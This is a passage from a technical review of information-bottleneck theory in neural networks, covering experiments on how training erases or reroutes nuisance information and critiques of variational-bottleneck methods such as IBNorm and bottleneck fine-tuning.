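| Supervised, prolonged weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Anchored, prolonged weight decay | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

The variance share fell by up to a thousandfold, but in every transformer run without weight decay, the information that affects the next symbol kept more than 90% of its original decodability. Across all experiments, the share fell below a tenth of its original value in 172 runs, and in 153 of those, decodability remained at least 90% of its original value.

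Two of these methods, reinforcement learning with κ = 1 and supervised training, earned almost the same reward (0.691 and 0.693). Reinforcement learning preserved all the nuisance information and left its use unchanged. Supervised training reduced its use to 15% of the original level and its share of the variance to 13% of the original share. The two methods therefore differed greatly in apparent compression but hardly at all in task performance.

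Training actually erased information only in a stress test that used strong weight decay for 50,000 steps, whereas the usual runs lasted 5,000 steps and had no weight decay. Under supervised training, the decodability of the part that matters only for later symbols was 0.69 after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 after 50,000. The anchored network kept 0.64 of it in the same test. These figures come from single runs, but they fit the earlier evidence from small networks that weight decay promotes compression. They also suggest that this effect is limited, since weight decay removed little of the information that was still necessary for the training objective.

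A low variance share did slow later learning. Li and colleagues froze each network and trained a new linear output layer on a task that depended on the nuisance variable. The new layer needed 154 to 244 steps on the original models and 233 to 432 after anchored training, and after supervised training it had still not learned the task in 2,000 steps. In networks whose nuisance variance had dropped two-hundredfold, a probe could still recover the belief with an R² of 0.93, but the new layer learned no faster than on an untrained network. A fall in a spectral measure may therefore mean that information is still present but has become harder for later training to use.

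### GRUs

The GRUs lost more of the unneeded information than the transformers did. In a version of the task where the nuisance variable changed slowly, information that matters only for later symbols kept 0.14 to 0.53 of its decodability at ordinary positions in the sequence in GRUs, compared with 0.79 to 0.95 in transformers. Li and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

They explain the difference by how each network uses its memory. A transformer can look back at the whole context when it reaches the marker, so training on the decision can leave its activations elsewhere almost unchanged. A GRU makes the decision from the same hidden state that it carries through the sequence, so a change made for the decision affects every step. Kopp and colleagues similarly found that pressure to compress at an LSTM's last step also compressed earlier steps.

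The shared state can also preserve information. Under anchored training with prolonged weight decay, the GRU kept all of the information that matters only for later symbols (0.99 to 1.02), while the transformer kept 0.64 of it. The GRU needed the full nuisance belief at the marker, and only the hidden state could carry it there.

After supervised training, the GRU also encoded information that it had almost stopped using to update its memory. A probe could still recover more than half of the information about later symbols, but swapping this information between sequences had only 1% of its original effect on the network's later predictions.

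In another version, the two variables were entangled, so that the nuisance variable was needed to interpret evidence about the task. For example, if a symbol is 0 when two hidden bits are equal and 1 when they differ, seeing it reveals the first bit only to someone who knows the second. In the entangled version, the GRU kept using the nuisance information under every training method. Information can be irrelevant to the current decision but necessary for later ones, and it would appear superfluous on an information plane with the current label as Y.

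### Open language models

Li and colleagues then compared three pretrained Qwen models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with their publicly released post-trained versions. Each model read 20,000 symbols from a hidden Markov model that it had never seen. Probes recovered the belief state with a peak R² between 0.85 and 0.99, and post-training changed the peak R² by at most 0.05. The part of the belief state that does not affect the next symbol was nearly as stable, apart from three larger changes in the smallest model.

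Over the same pairs, the effective rank in the later half of the network fell by 12% to 19%. The share of variance in the part that does not affect the next symbol rose by 9% to 40%, so the representation had contracted in other directions. Conklin and colleagues found little change in I(X;T) after pretraining, and the result in this experiment shows how effective rank can fall at that stage without a loss of decodable information about the context.

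They also trained two of the base models with a reward that ignored the nuisance variable, using six letters as symbols. All the nuisance information stayed decodable, but effective rank fell by between 16% and 61% in the smaller model. With an anchor, the preferences between equally rewarded letters eventually returned to those of the base model, as the formula predicts.

Without an anchor, the small transformers in the main experiment ended up choosing the same symbol within each class almost regardless of the past. The language models instead exaggerated their original preferences ten- to twentyfold, so their decisions depended more strongly on the nuisance information. Li and colleagues could not explain the difference by the training method or the length of training. On this point, the small transformers would have been a misleading guide to the larger models.

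### Reading compression off a plot

A downward curve in an information plane could come from erasure, rerouting, rescaling or a combination of these. Telling them apart requires both a probe that is insensitive to scale and an experiment that tests whether changing the information changes the output. None of the studies of language-model pretraining described earlier used both for information known to be irrelevant.

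The experiments by Li and colleagues do not settle the two-phase claim. They concern training after pretraining, when the network already encodes the nuisance variable, whereas the 2017 account describes a single run from random weights. The decision also takes only one step and does not affect what comes next. Even the controlled experiment with language models used artificial sequences, so the size of these effects on natural tasks is unknown.

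With linear probes, information in a nonlinear code would also count as erased. A transformer's hidden states almost always determine the whole prompt, so even a decodability of 0.001 need not mean that I(X;T) has fallen. This matters for a theory stated in terms of mutual information, but hardly matters in practice, because a network that cannot decode the information cannot use it either.

### What a summary of the context must retain

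Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, states the requirement for prediction in general terms. Let X be the context and Y the next token. A representation T is predictively sufficient if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | T)

for every context that can occur. For example, suppose someone picks one of two biased coins at random and keeps tossing it. One shows A 80% of the time and the other 20%. The number of As minus the number of Bs is then a sufficient summary. After AAB, ABA or BAA it is 1, and the chance that the next toss shows A is 0.68 in each case. The order of the tosses can go.

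Attention does not guarantee sufficiency, because it computes a weighted average of vectors from different positions, and different sets of vectors can have the same average. For example, −1 and 1 average to 0, as do two zeros, so a later layer cannot recover the squares of the numbers from their average. But if each vector is a list of next-token probabilities under one hypothesis, and the attention weights are the probabilities of the hypotheses, the average is the correct prediction and averaging loses nothing needed for it. Chedid gives conditions under which attention would work this way but no evidence that trained models meet them.

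When a summary is not sufficient, the cost splits into two parts:

average excess loss = I(X;Y|T) + error of the output step.

The first part is the information about Y that T has lost. The second arises when the output step makes poor use of the information T still contains. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one context and 0.1 and 0.9 in another, equally common context. If T is the same for both contexts, the best prediction is 0.5 for each token, which gives an average loss 0.368 nats higher than predicting the true probabilities would. An output step that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 instead adds another 0.020 nats. Better training of the output step could remove this addition, but no output step could remove the 0.368 nats.

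For a representation T computed from the input X, the lost information I(X;Y|T) equals I(X;Y) − I(T;Y). Since the data fix I(X;Y), reducing the lost information means raising I(T;Y), which accounts for the fitting phase. The formula does not include I(X;T), the quantity that compression lowers, so if training favours compression, something else must cause it, such as weight decay, limited capacity or the path that gradient descent takes.

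Sufficiency for the next token is also a weaker requirement than keeping the belief state. In the three-symbol cycle, a summary that merged the three pasts in the table would be sufficient for the next symbol but not for the one after. A transformer could still distinguish those pasts at the next step by attending to the earlier symbols, but a recurrent network that had merged them in its hidden state could not.

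## Training large models with an explicit bottleneck

Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so a fall in I(X;T) would be a finding about how networks learn. Researchers can also add the bottleneck to the training objective by penalising a network for keeping information about its input. If that network then compresses, the penalty is the obvious cause, and the result provides little evidence about networks trained without one. But this approach avoids part of the measurement problem, because the designer adds noise of a known form to T. The noise makes I(X;T) finite, and knowing its form gives a computable upper limit on the information.

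### The variational information bottleneck

*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard method. For each input x, an encoder network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of T, and T is a random draw from the Gaussian they define, p(t|x).

I(X;T) is the average divergence D[p(t|x) ‖ p(t)], where p(t) is the distribution of T over all inputs. Nobody can calculate p(t) for real data, so Alemi and colleagues replace it with a fixed distribution r(t), usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. This can only raise the average:

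average of D[p(t|x) ‖ r(t)] = I(X;T) + D[p(t) ‖ r(t)] ≥ I(X;T).

For the other term, a second network, the decoder, predicts the target from T with probabilities q(y|t). Its average prediction loss cannot be lower than H(Y|T), the uncertainty that T leaves about Y. Since I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T),

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − average prediction loss.

The data fix H(Y), so it drops out of the optimisation. Training then minimises

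average prediction loss + β × average of D[p(t|x) ‖ r(t)].

Here β multiplies the compression term, so a larger β means more compression, the reverse of the 1999 convention. For each Gaussian coordinate, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. It is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, and then T contains no information about X. To train through the random draw, one writes T = μ + σε, where ε is fresh Gaussian noise, and computes gradients for μ and σ as usual.

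The divergence has an exact value for each input, so estimating its average requires neither counting activation patterns nor training a critic. But it is only an upper limit. Suppose T has one coordinate and there are two equally likely inputs:

| Means | σ | Upper limit (bits) | True I(X;T) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 1.00 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| −1 and 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 |

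Between the first two rows, the means and the noise shrink by the same factor, so T identifies the input as well as before. The limit still falls by more than a bit. A falling limit therefore does not show that T is losing information, although a low limit guarantees that T has little.

Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with a bottleneck of 256 units. The error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network and 1.34% with dropout. The best competing result, from an earlier study that penalised overconfident predictions, was 1.17%, a difference of four errors on 10,000 test images. Alemi and colleagues describe the method as a decent regulariser, meaning a way to reduce overfitting, and do not argue that it is the best.

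The best results came when the upper limit on the information was between 10 and 100 bits, far more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit. The error rate rose sharply when stronger compression pushed the information below 3.3 bits. With a very small β, training shrank the noise almost to zero and the network overfitted.

Herwana and Kadian (2022), in *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference*, trained a small ReLU network with this loss on reconstructed MNIST digits. Their estimate of I(X;T) rose and then fell, which they took as confirmation of the two phases. The objective rewards the fall but does not specify that a rise comes first, so the order is of some interest. They were also surprised that the variance of T for a given input kept shrinking during the compression phase. Lower variance alone raises the upper bound on I(X;T), so the means probably moved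 closer to zero. As in the table, part of the fall could have come from a better match with r(t) rather than from lost information.

### Changing attention in a pretrained transformer

Training a large transformer from scratch with such a loss takes a lot of compute. In *Nonparametric Variational Regularisation of Pretrained Transformers*, Fehr and Henderson (2023) instead modified existing models without training them further. They used two versions of BART, a transformer that reads a text and writes a summary, each fine-tuned on a different collection of news articles.

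Fehr and Henderson treat each vector that attention averages as the centre of a Gaussian. They add one more component, the prior, centred on the average vector the model produces for its training texts. When the Gaussians are very narrow and the prior has almost no weight, the model writes exactly the same summaries as before. Widening the Gaussians or increasing the prior's weight makes attention depend less on the particular text.

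They scored summaries by Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary:

| Model | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Curation Corpus | SAMSum | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CNN/DailyMail, original | 29.99 | 13.12 | 24.99 | 22.42 | 9.26 |
| Same, modified | 29.33 | 13.99 | 25.04 | 22.60 | 9.41 |
| Trained on XSum, original | 16.61 | 36.42 | 14.37 | 18.33 | 13.43 |
| Same, modified | 19.42 | 36.25 | 17.61 | 21.94 | 15.25 |

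Both models got slightly worse on the kind of text they were trained on and better on every other kind, where the XSum model gained about two to four points. Storing the weights at lower precision, which also needs no training, produced no comparable gain.

Fehr and Henderson conclude that the modification removed information that the models had overfitted to. However, they tuned the strength of the modification on validation examples from each new collection, while the original models were not tuned this way. On SAMSum, a collection of chat dialogues, the modified XSum model also wrote shorter summaries, closer in length to the human ones, so some of the gain may come from adjusting length.

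The modified model also uses the mean of the distribution when it writes a summary, instead of sampling from it, so it is still deterministic and the noise does not limit I(X;T). The experiment shows that smoothing attention can help on unfamiliar text, but it does not measure how much information the smoothing removes.

### IBNorm

*IBNorm* (Zou and Zhou, 2025) builds the bottleneck idea into normalisation, so that it applies throughout training. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of a layer's activations from each activation and divides the result by their standard deviation. IBNorm first moves every activation towards the mean. If r is an activation's distance from the mean, the new distance is r/λ in the linear version, ln(1 + r/λ) in the logarithmic version and tanh(r/λ) in the third, where λ sets the strength.

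They trained LLaMA models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters and GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million, as well as residual networks and vision transformers. The language scores below are averages over six benchmarks, and the vision scores are accuracies on ImageNet, all in per cent:

| Network | LayerNorm | Linear IBNorm | Logarithmic IBNorm | Tanh IBNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 60 million | 19.20 | 19.97 | 20.55 | 20.25 |
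| LLaMA, 1 billion | 20.53 | 20.67 | 21.59 | 21.62 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 19.22 | 20.76 | 21.24 | 20.80 |
| Vision transformer, 8 layers | 71.54 | 75.82 | 76.83 | 76.46 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/16 | 81.09 | 82.53 | 83.69 | 83.71 |

The linear version of IBNorm is an unintended control because, by its published formula, it is the same function as LayerNorm, apart from rounding and a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing every distance by λ also divides the standard deviation by λ, so the normalisation that follows cancels the change. Yet the linear version gained 4.3 points in the eight-layer vision transformer, where the best version gained 5.3, and 1.5 points in GPT-2, where the best version gained 2.0. Something other than compression must have produced the linear version's gains.

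The learning rate is a likely cause of IBNorm's gain in the eight-layer transformer, since it was 0.0002 for IBNorm and 0.001 for LayerNorm. The residual networks also differed from their baselines in learning rate and weight decay. NormalNorm adds noise and is designed to *increase* the entropy of the activations, which is nearly the opposite of what IBNorm is designed to do. It still produced most of the same gain in the eight-layer transformer, reaching 75.25% with the same learning rate as LayerNorm.

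The results for the larger LLaMA models are harder to dismiss, because linear IBNorm scored almost the same as LayerNorm while the other two versions scored about a point higher. But all these models are weak. On GPQA, a four-choice science test that is one of the six benchmarks, the LLaMA models scored between 25% and 30%, and guessing would score 25%. Zou and Zhou also searched for the best λ. With λ = 8, the logarithmic version of the smallest model scored 18.81, below LayerNorm.

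Even a reliable gain would not show that IBNorm removes information. It adds no noise, and its compression step is invertible, as Zou and Zhou state in their proof. They prove that the step lowers differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables, which falls whenever a variable shrinks. Halving a variable, for example, lowers its differential entropy by one bit, but the original value can still be recovered. The matrix-based entropy they measure during training, on batches of 64 sequences, responds to the same kind of geometric change.

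### Bottleneck terms in fine-tuning

In *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the variational loss to fine-tune code-writing models with several billion parameters. They found that the pretrained models had already memorised much of the fine-tuning data, and argued that this kept the models from learning anything more general. They therefore computed a noisy representation from a middle layer, such as the twentieth, and added the variational loss for that representation to the usual training loss.

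They tested DeepSeek-Coder, with 7 billion parameters, on hardware-design problems written by people. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Training | One attempt | At least one of ten attempts | All ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 44.2 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.6 | 57.8 | 27.6 |
| With bottleneck loss | 52.0 | 55.8 | 48.1 |

The bottleneck made the model much more consistent but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. On a separate Python benchmark, Llama-3-8B's first-attempt success rate rose from 56.7% to 61.6%.

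These gains are large, but their cause is unclear. Ordinary fine-tuning has neither the noise nor the penalty, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. When Wang and colleagues removed the most memorised 10% of the training examples, ordinary fine-tuning also did substantially better on the first attempt, though the result depended strongly on how many examples they removed. Their objective keeps the usual loss for predictions made without the noisy code, so the upper limit applies to the code, not to everything the model passes from one layer to the next.

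In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of their objective separately. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to judge between answers in many languages. Such judges tend to prefer machine-translated text to human-written text. The method divides the representation into two parts. It compresses the part used for the judgement with the variational penalty, trains the other to capture features linked to the bias, and penalises correlation between them.

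| Terms in the objective | Accuracy (%) | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 89.85 | 0.031 |
| Without compression | 89.10 | 0.035 |
| Without bias capture | 88.55 | 0.039 |
| Without the correlation penalty | 88.20 | 0.091 |
| Compression only | 85.25 | 0.124 |

The bias score is the share of consistent judgements that favour the machine version. Removing compression did the least harm, lowering accuracy by 0.75 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues warn that compression alone may discard useful features and keep simpler, misleading ones. The last row is consistent with this warning.

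More compression can also make a model worse. *VIB-AVSR* (2026) inserts variational bottlenecks into a language model that transcribes speech from sound and video. With background chatter, one bottleneck did not reliably suppress the noise. Two bottlenecks, placed after the fourth and eighth layers, gave the lowest average error rate. Adding a third made transcription worse in every condition, including clean speech.

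Some objectives are called information bottlenecks but do not limit information about the input. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) considers a common fine-tuning penalty, the divergence between the new model's predictions and a reference model's, and interprets it as an upper bound on I(X;T), where T is the model's output. But the derivation by Alemi and colleagues requires r(t) to be the same for every input, and a reference model's predictions change with the prompt. A model that matches the reference exactly has a penalty of zero, however much its output reveals about the prompt.

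### Separating compression from regularisation

As with the recurrent networks trained with noise, the noise may help for reasons other than compression. *Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning* (2026) uses a bottleneck inside the layers of a vision-language model and presents the bottleneck, alongside dropout, as a form of regularisation. Removing the penalty does not cleanly test whether the noise or the penalty matters, because training may then shrink the noise as well, as Alemi and colleagues observed. A better control would fix the noise at the level the penalised network learned, remove the penalty and compare test results. A comparison with dropout and weight decay, tuned with equal care, would show whether the bottleneck adds anything to ordinary regularisation.

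If compression did cause the gains, that would suggest that ordinary training leaves some irrelevant information in place, because a network that had already discarded all of it would gain little from a penalty on it. The gains would therefore not support the claim that standard training follows the bottleneck principle. Fedzechkina and colleagues also note that nothing guarantees convergence to an optimal bottleneck, and that residual connections tend to work against compression. This is hard to reconcile with Conklin and colleagues' view that ordinary pretraining brings large models close to optimal compression.

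A penalty on T also does not prevent memorisation in the weights, so a lookup table of the training examples could satisfy it. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, penalise the weights instead. Their objective adds the number of bits needed to describe a transformer's weights to the number needed to encode the labels given its predictions. For an algorithmic task, they hand-built a simple solution that scored well on this objective and generalised well. Standard optimisers starting from random weights did not find such a solution, so an objective that favours compression does not ensure that training will produce a compressed model.
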